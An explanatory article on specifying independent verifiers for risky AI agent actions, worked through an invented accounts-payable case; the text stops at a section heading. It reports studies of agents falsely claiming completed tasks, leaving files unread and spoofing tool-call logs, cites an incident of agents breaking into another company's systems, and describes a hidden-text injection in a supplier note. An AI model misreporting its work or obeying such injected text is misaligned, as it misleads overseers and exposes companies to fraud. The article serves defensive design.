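# Independent verifiers for high-risk and critical AI agent actions: specifying and checking their separation from the agent

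## What an independent verifier does

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal with limited human supervision. An agent connected to a company's accounts software can read an invoice, match it to an order, send the money and write a note saying that the payment went through. An independent verifier is a person, a program or a second AI model that checks whether the payment was right. It is independent if the agent and its operators cannot steer or alter the check, and if its errors do not simply repeat the agent's.

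Independent verification is much older than AI. Sion and April point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) that standards for critical software already require verification to be independent of development. For agents that pay bills or change records, there is no settled definition yet. Most of the proposed schemes come from 2026 preprints (papers posted before peer review), and there are more proposals than experiments.

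An action, in this field, is best understood as one step by an agent that changes something outside it, such as a payment, a deletion or a software release. Reading a ledger or adding up a column does not count. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a ranking that starts from much the same line. It has twelve classes, beginning with reading and computing, which leave nothing to reverse, and ending with an agent that creates other agents or hands them credentials. Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read ranks as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. (The ranking leaves data theft out of account.)

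The point of effect is the last moment at which anyone can stop an action before it changes something outside the agent. For a payment, that is the instant before the bank accepts the order. After that, a verifier can no longer prevent a wrong payment and can only detect it and start recovering the money. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes checking the authorisation again at exactly the point of effect, because a genuine approval may be out of date by then. This is an engineering design for which Koch claims no production results.

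### An accounts-payable agent

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example, in which a company's accounts-payable agent takes 20,000 actions a month. The company sorts these into risk tiers by how much harm each action could do and how reversible it is. It rates 19,000 as low risk and 800 as medium. The 180 high-risk actions are payments of 10,000 to 100,000 euros, and the 20 critical ones are larger payments and changes to a supplier's bank details.

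High and critical actions together make up 1% of the volume, but the high-tier payments alone move between 1.8 and 18 million euros a month. A change to a supplier's bank details moves no money when the agent makes it, but every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account and look normal.

### Verification, authorisation, monitoring and audit

Suppose an email arrives, apparently from a supplier, with a new bank account number, and the agent prepares to update the supplier's record. Authorisation determines whether the agent may change bank details at all, and the accounts software gives it that permission. Monitoring shows what the agent is doing, which here looks like a routine update at a normal hour. Verification establishes whether this particular change is correct and acceptable, which requires somebody to ring the supplier on a number the company held before the email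 came. Without that check, if a fraudster wrote the email, the money can go to the fraudster even when authorisation and monitoring both work as intended.

An audit covers the whole arrangement over a period. An auditor who pulls a year's worth of bank-detail changes might find that nobody made the phone call for a third of them. This is useful to know, but it comes too late to stop the payments already made.

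The quality standard ISO 9000 defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. The *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats this definition. A verifier for an agent therefore needs written requirements to check against, and objective evidence beyond the agent's own statement that it met them. The NIST entry also lists another meaning, checking that a person is who they claim to be. A login system that verifies an agent in this sense confirms its identity but does not check its actions, such as a payment.

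Koch draws a related distinction for records, in which a system has to separate whether an action was eligible to run, whether it ran, whether someone observed its outcome, and whether that outcome was acceptable. Even a genuine trace (the step-by-step log of an agent's run) may not show whether the result was good.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

A check by the same agent in the same context is a self-check, and recent measurements indicate that it is weak evidence. It would take the least extra work, because the agent already has the invoice and the order in its context and writes a summary when it finishes.

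Agents sometimes falsely report that they have completed a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of customer-service agents in a simulation that judged success by the state of a database. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer that the job was done. For example, an agent might say it had processed a refund when the database showed none. The share was 3% in the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. The gap is large, but Advani acknowledges that one such setting cannot isolate its cause.

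An agent can also write a report that is honest in every line and still worthless. Sion and April describe how this happens with coding agents. The agent forms a reading of the specification, then writes both the program and the tests from that reading. If the reading is wrong, the program and the tests share the same error, so every test passes even though the program doesn't meet the specification. In accounts payable, a supplier might invoice 14,200 euros and enclose a credit note for 1,500. The agent overlooks the credit note, pays 14,200, and then compares the payment with the amount it took from the invoice. The two amounts match, and repeating the comparison would not reveal the error.

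A verifier can also check what the agent never looked at. Sion and April seeded 46 faults in three small software services and measured what share of them different sets of tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85.1%. Tests from a verifier that worked in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. The revealing faults were in behaviour that the builder had coded correctly but never tested. One involved the key that stops a repeated payment request from paying twice. The builder had correctly tied the key to the user, and the seeded fault tied it to the login session instead. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten trials, while the verifier's tests caught them in six. The study was small, and the two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults.

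Agents also skip parts of the job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to fit in the context window (the text a model can take in at once). A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. By this lenient count, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete runs were misleading. In most of the misleading reports, the agent claimed a complete review; in the rest, it didn't mention the unread files. Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed completeness, compared with 32.4% in runs where they read at least part of every file.

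Smyth and colleagues made their scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. An accounts-payable agent might do much better, but nobody could establish that from its own reports.

In theory, rewards make the problem worse. Sion and April argue that if the agent's task ends when its program passes the visible tests, the tests act as a reward, and far more programs can pass a limited set of tests than satisfy the specification. Their own experiment showed neither this effect nor the shared misreading, because the builder's finished programs were correct every time. They point instead to other people's studies of larger tasks. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training has a similar effect on reports, because a grader who sees only a convincing summary may score an honest admission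 of partial work below a claim of completion.

Circumstances also affect how often agents falsely report that a step is complete. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the experimenters withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, although the step was still unfinished. Accounts-payable work involves many such hand-overs, especially to the bank's system.

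*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately ten command-line agents check their own work. For each run, the researchers rebuilt the state of the machine at the point where the agent had its first complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own conclusion. The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct.

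That last figure depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks and would be far better for routine invoices, but many wrong actions could still get through. Assume that 200 of the 20,000 monthly actions are wrong and that a self-check catches them at the rate Luo and colleagues measured. About 77 wrong actions would then pass each month. Because nearly all the other actions are right, more than 99% of the passes would still be correct, and the check would look reliable to the company despite those errors.

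Self-checks do help agents improve their solutions. In the same runs, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. That is a good reason to let agents keep checking their work, but it doesn't justify counting the result as verification.

### Barings, 1995

Banks have faced the same problem with people in the agent's role. In February 1995 the British merchant bank Barings collapsed over the trading of Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Leeson both traded and controlled the back office, which records and settles trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the official inquiry's findings. For two and a half years he took unauthorised positions, manipulated his transaction records and hid the losses in secret accounts. The draft accounts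 for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million and left out cumulative losses of more than £200 million. The losses reached £827 million by 27 February 1995 and £927 million once the positions were closed out, compared with the group's recorded capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994.

Barings had most of the other arrangements in some form. It authorised Leeson only to carry out arbitrage, a supposedly low-risk trade on price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. It also had information it could have used for monitoring. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament in July 1995 that some information about the account in which Leeson hid the losses was available in London, but that nobody analysed it (Hansard, 1995).

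Barings' internal audit of August 1994, which *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings* quotes, found the individual controls satisfactory but warned that the general manager could override them, since he could both start a transaction and see to its settlement. The auditors recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so.

Nobody outside Leeson's control checked the transactions themselves. London sent Singapore the money that covered the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position. The Chancellor said that if managers had examined the supporting information, they should have discovered that it was meaningless.

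An October 2026 opinion article in Observer applies this lesson to AI, arguing that if there is only one official record of an agent's actions, it must be out of that agent's reach. The parallel with Leeson is more about the arrangement than the motive, since he set out to deceive, while the measurements of false reports above require no assumption about intent.

### Lu's account of the verifier

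*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes an independent verifier that checks, against defined criteria, whether a safety control works as intended. Neither the agents under test nor the software that carried out the operation can change those criteria or the supporting records. The verifier writes down what it checked, the evidence, and any findings it could not resolve. Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is writing about testing AI systems rather than about agents in a business, and her verifier is a design pattern that no experiment yet supports.

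Lu's example is an agent that someone has stopped. The agent may have launched a program that keeps running without it, delegated work, or scheduled a task for later. In one case, a program starts a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers more activity. A shutdown controller cancels the work and revokes access. The verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work, because a message from the controller that shutdown is complete would not establish that none remain. Where the danger is immediate, Lu wants the agent stopped first and the shutdown verified afterwards, so that the check never delays it.

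The verifier here needs much less ability than the agent, because checking whether a process is still running does not require solving the task the process was for. Lu calls this solve-verify asymmetry and adds that it does not hold for every safety property. In accounts payable, for example, it is easy to compare the account number on a payment with a protected copy of the supplier file, but judging whether a consultant's fee was fair for the work is probably as hard as anything the agent does.

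For the 14,200-euro invoice, the "defined criteria" could be that the payment equals the invoice less any credit notes on file. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, a practice guide for machine-learning engineers, lists the usual types of criteria, including plausible value ranges, business rules and consistency with the inputs. The verifier has to fetch the credit notes from the ledger, because the agent's summary will omit any that the agent overlooked. *Veritas* (2026) similarly points out that an agent can say it cancelled a booking when it didn't, and that only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

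The records need protection because a verifier that relies on faked ones would be checking a false account of what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, from the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls, which are faked entries in the log of the agent's actions.

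Lu separates monitoring from verification. Her silent monitor observes the agent through a one-way channel, because feedback might change the agent's behaviour. The verifier may run additional tests and must reach a finding, even an inconclusive one. If nobody at the supplier answers the phone, the record of the bank-detail change should show that the call went unanswered and the question remains open. Similarly, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that "verified" should never appear without the validator's name, its evidence, its separation from the actor and the rule it used to decide when to stop checking.

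A successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. For example, it can confirm that a payment matches the invoice, the order and the credit note to the cent, but not that the goods arrived, unless the criteria include delivery. Lu also calls for a new check whenever the relevant configuration changes.

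## Writing down what the verifier must be separate from

A company can call almost any second check "independent". *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public descriptions of agent systems, 46 of them research papers, for evidence that the verifier was separate from the agent. Four made the separation clear, and another 36 mentioned a reviewer, a test or a critic but left its separation vague. A single coder made these judgments, and the systems may have unpublished controls, so the count shows how people describe their verifiers, not how well the verifiers work. A requirement for the accounts-payable agent has to be more exact than most of those descriptions.

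### Three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

The usual starting point is IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. An annex to the 2004 edition defines independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial (IEEE, 2005). The annex is informative, meaning it explains the standard without adding requirements. The edition is also out of date, since IEEE (2025) lists 1012-2024 as the active one. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* describes the agency's own verification programme using the same three parameters.

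Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, and use their own test tools. IEEE allows the two sides to share ordinary support software, such as compilers, and simulators that would cost too much to build twice. The verifiers must then test the shared tools for errors that could hide errors in the product. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use do not need this testing, and for those the annex emphasizes checking the input data.

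Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the verification. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and sends its findings to the developers and the programme's management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Leeson's back office in Singapore had no managerial independence because he ran it.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls the verification budget, so the developers cannot stop an unwelcome inquiry by moving the money elsewhere. NASA funds its programme from a central directorate, although projects may also pay for services directly. *SWE-141*, a page from an older edition of NASA's software handbook, describes an exception. If the central programme cannot afford to cover a project that qualifies for independent verification, the project must pay for the work itself or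 obtain a waiver.

These parameters can vary separately. IEEE describes five common forms of verification and rates each form's parameters as rigorous, conditional or minimal. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation does the work and all three are rigorous. In the "modified" form, the verifiers report to a main contractor who also develops part of the system, which weakens only managerial independence. In the "internal" form, the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not write the software, and all three are conditional. These staff may share the assumptions that hid an error from their colleagues and may feel peer pressure, and the development group controls their budget. A company whose employees check its own agent is using roughly this form.

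### The same three kinds for agents

Sion and April adapt the parameters to agents that write software. For technical independence, the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or outputs, and it may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the builder's orchestration loop (the software that decides which step runs next) must not start, configure or stop the verifier.

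They replace financial independence with incentive independence, under which the verifier's objective has no connection to the builder's success. A verifier that earns a reward whenever the pipeline passes has the same incentive as the builder. Financial dependence can still be a problem, though, because if the accounts-payable department pays for every call to the verifier's model, it can save money by making fewer calls.

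Sion and April also restrict what passes between the two sides. The verifier withholds its tests and returns only a reproducible counterexample: the input, what happened, and which guarantee was violated. This is less than human developers get under IEEE 1012, where they receive the findings at the same time as management. Sion and April withhold the tests because an agent that could see them might start working towards them. The verifier also does not repair what it finds. If it did, it would become a second builder with a builder's incentives, and somebody else would have to check the repair.

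Only the technical part of this has been tested experimentally. In Sion and April's study, a fresh-context verifier running on the builder's model beat the builder's own tests. A verifier from another provider found 85.1% of the seeded faults, the same share as the builder's own tests. A different model may add nothing, or this particular model may have been worse at writing tests, and results from one pair of models can't show which explanation is right. The managerial and incentive rules are based on argument and long practice with human verifiers.

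### Koch's five classes

Koch proposes a single scale with five classes:

- **I0, self-check.** The same agent checks its work in the same context.
- **I1, context-separated.** The check runs in a fresh context, which reduces the influence of what the agent remembers and already believes.
- **I2, role-separated.** A separate verifier role does the check, with protected requirements and test inputs.
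- **I3, authority-separated.** The verifier has an authenticated identity and cannot modify the thing under evaluation, the policy or the criteria.
- **I4, organisationally independent.** A separate qualified person, team or entity does the check, where the governing rules require one.

A second call to an AI model does not reach I3 or I4 just because it uses another prompt or another model. Koch expects people to make this mistake. His test plan for the scheme includes a case in which someone labels a fresh-context check as organisational independence, and the system should reject it.

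Koch sets the minimum class for each critical claim rather than once for the whole task. This is useful for a bank-detail change, which involves several claims, including that the agent copied the new account number correctly from the email and that the supplier really asked for the change. A fresh-context check might be enough for the copying, but the supplier's request needs much more because that is where the fraud would be. If a company set one class for the whole task, it would either check the copying more than necessary or check the request too little.

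The scale has two weaknesses for someone drafting a requirement. The definitions do not state that each class includes the ones below it, so a manager in another department who reads only the agent's own notes might seem to qualify for I4. They also do not mention shared tools or data sources, and the model comes up only in the warning about second calls.

### Grading control and shared components

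*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sets out a scheme for audits of agents that covers shared components directly. Its questions apply just as well to a check on a single action. The scheme has three axes, each graded from 0 to 3. P (principal) concerns who controls the verifier. S (substrate) concerns which components the verifier and the agent share: the model, the data used to align it, the tools and connectors, the guardrails (filters that block certain inputs or actions) and the hosting. E grades how well the evidence resists tampering.

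| Grade | P: who controls the verifier | S: what it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the agent's owner hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools; at most a shared cloud |
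| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, a separate data path, and a lineage that others can verify |

A person who redoes a check shares none of the listed components with the agent, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat that check as grade 3 on S. A fixed-rule program has no model to share, and they grade it only by its data path. A program that reads the same records through the same connector as the agent is subject to the same connector faults.

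Grading S requires the lineage of both the verifier and the agent, which is the list of models, tools, rules, data sources and hosts each depends on. Vendors do not always disclose this. When either lineage is missing, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap S at 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". They expect vendors to object. The cap is generous, if anything, because the verifier may still deserve a 0. For example, a product sold as a "proprietary verification model" could turn out to be the agent's own model under another name.

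The lineage also has to describe what is actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning. An inventory listing the package's name and version would have been accurate but would have missed the problem.

### Testing the weakest-link rule

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for this by imagining someone who wants a favourable verdict that the agent doesn't deserve. That person needs to defeat only one axis, because a verifier under the wrong control will approve anything, one with the same components as the agent will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support any account of events. On this view, a regulator-appointed auditor who runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events has grade 0, whereas averaging the three grades would give 1.

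The argument works if a 2 on one axis represents about as much protection as a 2 on another, but nobody has established this. The grades are three separate rankings, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the lowest label doesn't necessarily mean the weakest protection.

Their own model shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the agent has made an error and missed it. The model treats the verifier as useful if it catches the error and if the team in charge then reports it. Where the records are good enough to show the error at all, the chance of success is

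chance of success = chance of catching × chance of reporting.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a team that catches an error reports it 60% of the time at P = 1, 90% at P = 2 and 100% at P = 3. They also make assumptions about how often the two sides fail together, which put the chance of catching the error at about 10%, 29%, 51% and 86% for S = 0, 1, 2 and 3. They chose these figures as inputs to explore the model, and no one has measured them on real agents.

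A verifier with P = 1, S = 2 and E = 2 has an overall grade of 1, and its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.51, or about 31%. Suppose the company can afford one improvement. If it hires an outside firm, P rises to 2, the overall grade rises to 2, and the chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.51, or about 46%. If it removes the remaining shared components instead, S rises to 3 and the chance of success rises to 0.6 × 0.86, or about 52%, but the overall grade stays at 1. A manager who chose the improvement that raised the grade would therefore hire the outside firm, even though removing the shared components gives a higher chance of success.

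Even that conclusion is shaky, because the 86% assumes that a group of models from different vendors would share very few misses with the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander also try a more cautious reading, in which the figure for the hardest errors stays at 51% and raising S brings no gain. I would not use these numbers to choose between two suppliers.

The grade also depends on how finely each scale is divided. P has no level for a team inside the company with its own reporting line to the board. If a later version added one between the present levels 1 and 2, outside firms would move from 2 to 3, and an arrangement now graded (2, 3, 3) would become (3, 3, 3). Its overall grade would rise from 2 to 3 even though the arrangement had not changed.

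Taking the minimum is still better than averaging. Ghanem and Al-Bander computed all 64 combinations of grades and compared each overall score with the model's worst case across four kinds of fault. The average was too high in 92.2% of cases, and the minimum was too high in 26.6%. Multiplying the three grades gave a score that was too high in 15.6% of cases, but it was too low more often than the minimum was.

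The rule is most convincing when an axis scores 0. Combinations with a 0 on any axis averaged 1.3% in the worst case, against 30.7% for the others. Part of that gap comes from assuming that self-review is worth nothing, but the gap remains large when that assumption is relaxed. A requirement can therefore treat a 0 on any axis as disqualifying for important actions, and otherwise set a separate minimum for each axis according to the action's risk.

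### One arrangement under both schemes

Suppose the company runs a second copy of the agent's model to check bank-detail changes. The copy starts in a fresh context, and the financial controller's team operates it. It reads its data through the same connector as the agent.

Under Koch's scheme, the fresh context gives at least I1. If the controller's team keeps the criteria where the agent cannot touch them, the arrangement reaches I2. If the copy also runs under its own authenticated account, which cannot edit supplier records, the policy or the criteria, the arrangement arguably reaches I3. I4 would be a stretch even though another team is involved, because that team only operates the program and no qualified person judges the change.

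Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss nearly the same arrangement, in which an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to recheck a procurement agent. They give this arrangement 1 on P and 0 on S. Its overall grade is 0, the same as for an agent that vouches for itself.

So one verifier can rank near the top of one scheme and at the bottom of the other, because the schemes record different things. Koch's classes cover what the verifier remembers, what it may change and who is behind it, while the S grade covers only what the verifier is made of. The S grade ignores how much of the conversation the verifier has seen, so a copy of the agent that has read all the agent's reasoning and a copy that has read none of it both get 0.

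Each scheme misses a failure that the other would catch. A supplier's note might contain hidden text that tells any AI reading it to treat the new account as already confirmed. Text that fools the agent will probably fool a copy of it too, even if the copy runs under a separate account with limited permissions, so Koch's I3 would give false comfort here. In the earlier example, the agent overlooked a credit note. A fresh copy that goes through the ledger has a decent chance of finding it, while a copy that inherits the agent's conversation starts from the agent's conclusion, but the S grade is 0 for both.

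Sion and April's experiment, in which the same-model verifier did best, suggests that a 0 on S does not mean a verifier is useless. But the experiment tested software with accidental faults, and nobody was trying to deceive the verifier. For a fraudulent change of bank details, I would be more concerned about the shared model than this result alone suggests.

### A sample clause for a bank-detail change

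The two schemes record different facts, so the safest requirement states the facts and lets the reader work out the grades. The clause below is an invented example for the accounts-payable company. It does not specify whether the verifier is a person, a program or an AI model.

> No change to a supplier's bank details takes effect until the verifier has recorded a pass for that exact change. The accounts software starts the verifier for every proposed change. Only the financial controller's team may configure, pause or stop the verifier or alter its criteria; the agent, its orchestrator and the accounts-payable team may not. The verifier has its own account, which neither the agent nor the accounts-payable team can use. The account can read the proposed change and write to the verification record, but it cannot edit supplier records, send payments or alter the criteria. The verifier reads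 the proposed change directly from the accounts software and takes the supplier's phone number from a directory that only the controller's team can edit. The agent's summary does not count as evidence. The verifier may share the company's cloud host and accounts database with the agent, but not the agent's model family, prompts, rule files or connectors. An undisclosed component counts as shared. The verifier does not correct what it finds, but reports a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result to the controller and the accounts-payable team at the same time. The agent receives only the failed criterion and the values that failed it. A corrected request counts as a new change and needs a new check. Only the financial controller may overrule a fail, by name and with a written reason.

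An inspector could show any of these items to be false if it were. The inspector can log in with the agent's credentials and try to pause the verifier, or list what the verifier's account is allowed to do. For item 4, the inspector would compare the models, rule files and connectors the verifier has loaded at the time with the agent's, rather than rely on a purchasing document. An inspector cannot test "The verifier shall have independence class I3" in this way until somebody has translated it into facts like these.

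Item 3 guards against a slower version of the fraud. The fraudster first writes to say that the supplier's phone number has changed, and the agent updates the contact record. A month later the fraudster sends the new bank details. A verifier that rings the number on file will then reach the fraudster, who will confirm them. The verifier therefore has to get the number from a source that the agent has never been able to write to.

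Item 6 deals with a problem that more signatures would not solve. Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that one person can have the final say over several approval steps. If the head of accounts payable can overrule both the verifier and a second reviewer, that person still controls the decision despite the two checks. The paper is a theoretical framework without field data, but anyone can check whether a given company has this problem by asking who can release a change after it fails a check.

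Under Koch's scheme, the clause supports I3. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's, it gets a 1 on P because the controller's team belongs to the same company. An AI verifier from another vendor with its own tools would get a 2 on S. A 3 requires a separate data path, which the shared database rules out. The overall grade cannot exceed 1. If the company wants a 2 on P, it needs an outside firm for its bank-detail changes.

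A clause of this sort cannot rule out every shared component. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention one that no software inventory lists, a mistake made by both the person who configured the agent and the person who wrote the verifier's criteria. If both believe that an email from the supplier's usual address is sufficient proof, the fraud will go through even when the verifier is perfectly separate from the agent. The best available answer is IEEE 1012's requirement that verifiers form their own understanding of the problem. In practice, somebody on the controller's team should write the criteria from the company's payment policy, not from the agent's instructions.

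A verifier's independence is also separate from how much it checks. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) lists orientation, scope and independence as three distinct dimensions of verification. A verifier could meet all six items and still check only the account number, not whether the supplier exists.

### How a loose clause fails

A shorter version of the requirement might read, "An independent AI verifier shall check all changes to supplier bank details before they take effect." A software team could satisfy this version in an afternoon, even though it sounds firm. It would permit each of the following designs.

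In one design, the agent's orchestrator launches the verifier as the last step of the job, which is convenient because it already has the request. But this also gives the orchestrator control over whether the check happens, which instructions the verifier gets and what follows a fail. Orchestrators commonly retry failed steps. If the verifier wrongly passes a fraudulent change 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A retry setting meant for network errors can cause this without anyone intending it. If the final record keeps only the last attempt, it will show a pass and omit the earlier fails. Item 1 of the sample clause rules out this design because it doesn't allow the orchestrator to start the verifier.

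In another case, the verifier runs on a different vendor's model but reads through the agent's connector. Suppose the connector returns at most 50 documents per supplier, and the letter in which the supplier warned of fraudulent emails is number 51. Neither the agent nor the verifier sees the letter, but their agreement looks like confirmation. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a similar limit in a real system, at a verification company that kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the company's reader had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could take in at once, so the company excluded them as possibly incomplete. Any second checker using that reader would have received the same cut-off pages. The remedy in IEEE 1012 for a shared tool is to test it before relying on it, which here means asking the connector for the documents of a supplier with more than 50 and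 counting what comes back. The sample clause is stricter and forbids the shared connector.

In the last design, the verifier has its own model, account and team, but it receives only the agent's summary: "Supplier requested new bank details. Confirmed by phone. Ready to update." The verifier finds the summary complete and consistent with policy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a human reviewer who gets a summary from the system that acted can have the same blind spot, and that a different model may still depend on the same incomplete record. Here a senior manager from another department might rate I4 under Koch, and a model from another vendor might score 2 on S. Either would approve the change, because their only evidence of the phone call is the agent's claim that it took place.

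## Setting the required independence by risk tier

Applying the sample clause for bank-detail changes to all 20,000 of the agent's monthly actions would take far too much time. If a person spent three minutes checking each action, the checks would take 1,000 hours a month. The company therefore sorts actions into risk tiers and sets an independence floor for each tier, which is the minimum separation required between the verifier and the agent.

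Actions should be sorted into tiers carefully, because one placed too low won't get the check that would have caught it. There is little evidence on where to draw the lines between tiers. Engineering standards have linked independence to risk for decades, but only for assessing designs. The schemes for agents are proposals, and their only numbers come from a model with assumed parameters.

### Placing an action in a tier

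*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, sorts agent actions by impact and reversibility. For accounts payable, it also helps to consider how long an error would go unnoticed and how many people or systems it would affect. The company can work through these factors in four steps. At each step, it should consider a plausible bad case, such as a fraudulent request, because nearly every action looks harmless in the usual case.

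1. Put a figure on the harm. For a payment, this is normally the amount. The example company starts payments under 1,000 euros in the low tier, payments from there up to 10,000 in the medium tier, payments of 10,000 to 100,000 in the high tier and anything larger in the critical tier.
2. Estimate how long an error would go unnoticed, and count all the harm up to that point.
3. Ask how the company would put the error right. A regular supplier that receives too much will usually issue a credit note. If recovery depends on a stranger's cooperation, the action goes up one tier.
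4. Count who else the error would reach. A wrong due date in one reminder is a nuisance, but the same mistake in a message to 3,000 suppliers could take weeks to sort out. An action that reaches many suppliers, or feeds another system, goes up one tier.

Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, so a company that stopped at step 1 would rate the change as low. Suppose the supplier receives 30,000 euros a month and complains after the second missed payment. By then 60,000 euros have gone to the wrong account, which puts the change in the high tier at step 2. The account belongs to a stranger, so step 3 moves the change to critical.

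For a supplier that receives 400 euros a month, the same steps give a risk rating of only medium. The company rates every bank-detail change as critical anyway, because next month's invoice could be much larger and there are fewer than 20 changes a month to check.

The amounts are invented, and another company should set its own according to the losses it could absorb.

### Why the tier belongs to the action and not the tool

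Risk tiers should be set for each action, even though setting them for each tool would be simpler, because the agent may use the same payment tool to send 40 euros to a stationer and 90,000 to a builder. If the company rated the whole tool as low risk, the builder's payment would go through with hardly any check, while a high rating would have reviewers spending their time on small payments.

The risk of a payment depends on its context as well as its amount. Sending 4,000 euros to an account added yesterday is riskier than making a routine payment of the same amount to the landlord on the first of the month. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends combining fixed properties of the operation with signals about the particular request, including its frequency, time of day and source, and any recent anomalies.

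Safety engineers treat machines in much the same way. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) gives recommendations from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health for electronic controls in mines. The assessment covers a given make and model of machine at a specific mining site. If the machine's use changes, it may need a new design and new tests.

### Why the agent must not set its own tier

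AWS warns against letting a language model decide the risk of a request if the model reads the untrusted content the request is based on. A fraudster's email could include the line "routine correction, no review needed", and a model that reads it may rate the change as low risk. A second model has the same weakness if it reads the same email. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, with a model's rating as an optional input that the rules check again. For accounts payable, the safest version would let a model raise a tier but never lower one.

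Even without a fraudster, an agent that has misunderstood an action will probably misjudge its risk, for example by describing a change of account number as a "contact update". The rules should therefore be based on which field the action will change, not on the agent's description of it.

Koch keeps the risk level, the task and the policy where the agent cannot write to them. He also freezes the risk level and the acceptance criteria once verification begins, so a team cannot respond to a failed check by relaxing the rules and trying again. People can still propose new rules, but these apply only to later cases. For the accounts-payable agent, the controller's team would own the tier rules, as it owns the verifier's criteria.

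Fixed rules will have gaps because nobody can list every action in advance. If a software update lets the agent issue refunds, for example, there may be no rule for refunds yet. The company can treat any unlisted type of action as high-risk until the controller's team has classified it. It also has to enforce the tier somewhere the agent can't bypass. AWS does this at the gateway, which the agent's tool calls must pass through before they run.

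### Catching small actions that add up

Suppose the agent prepares five payments of 9,000 euros to one supplier in the same week. Each counts as medium risk because it is below 10,000 euros, but together they total 45,000. This might be fraud, or the agent might have split a large payment because the accounts software rejected it but accepted smaller ones.

The remedy is to set the tier by a running total as well as the individual amount. For each proposed payment, the accounts software adds the amount to everything sent to the same recipient in the past 30 days. The totals here are 9,000, 18,000, 27,000, 36,000 and 45,000 euros, so every payment from the second onwards gets a high-tier check. Because the first has already gone out under a medium-tier check, the verifier should examine the whole group when it reaches the second payment, while there may still be time to recall the first.

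If a running total counts only completed payments, five requests submitted in the same minute will each be checked against a total of zero. The total needs to include pending payments and payments by any other agent or employee. It should go by bank account number as well as supplier name, because a fraudster could set up two supplier records that pay into one account. Even then, a fraudster could take 9,000 euros every 31 days and never have two payments in the same window. That is 108,000 euros in a year, so the company needs a second total over twelve months with its own limit.

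The running total causes false alarms. A cleaning firm that sends a genuine 9,000-euro invoice every week would trigger a high-tier check nearly every time. To avoid this, AWS describes letting a reviewer approve a pattern once, after which matching actions go ahead without a new approval. The approval has to be narrow and revocable, such as "up to 9,000 euros a week to this account under this contract", and the riskiest actions should either not qualify or need regular reconfirmation. AWS points out that the human judgement then takes place when the reviewer approves the pattern. A careless approval would reopen the gap that the running total was meant to close.

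### How older safety standards link independence to risk

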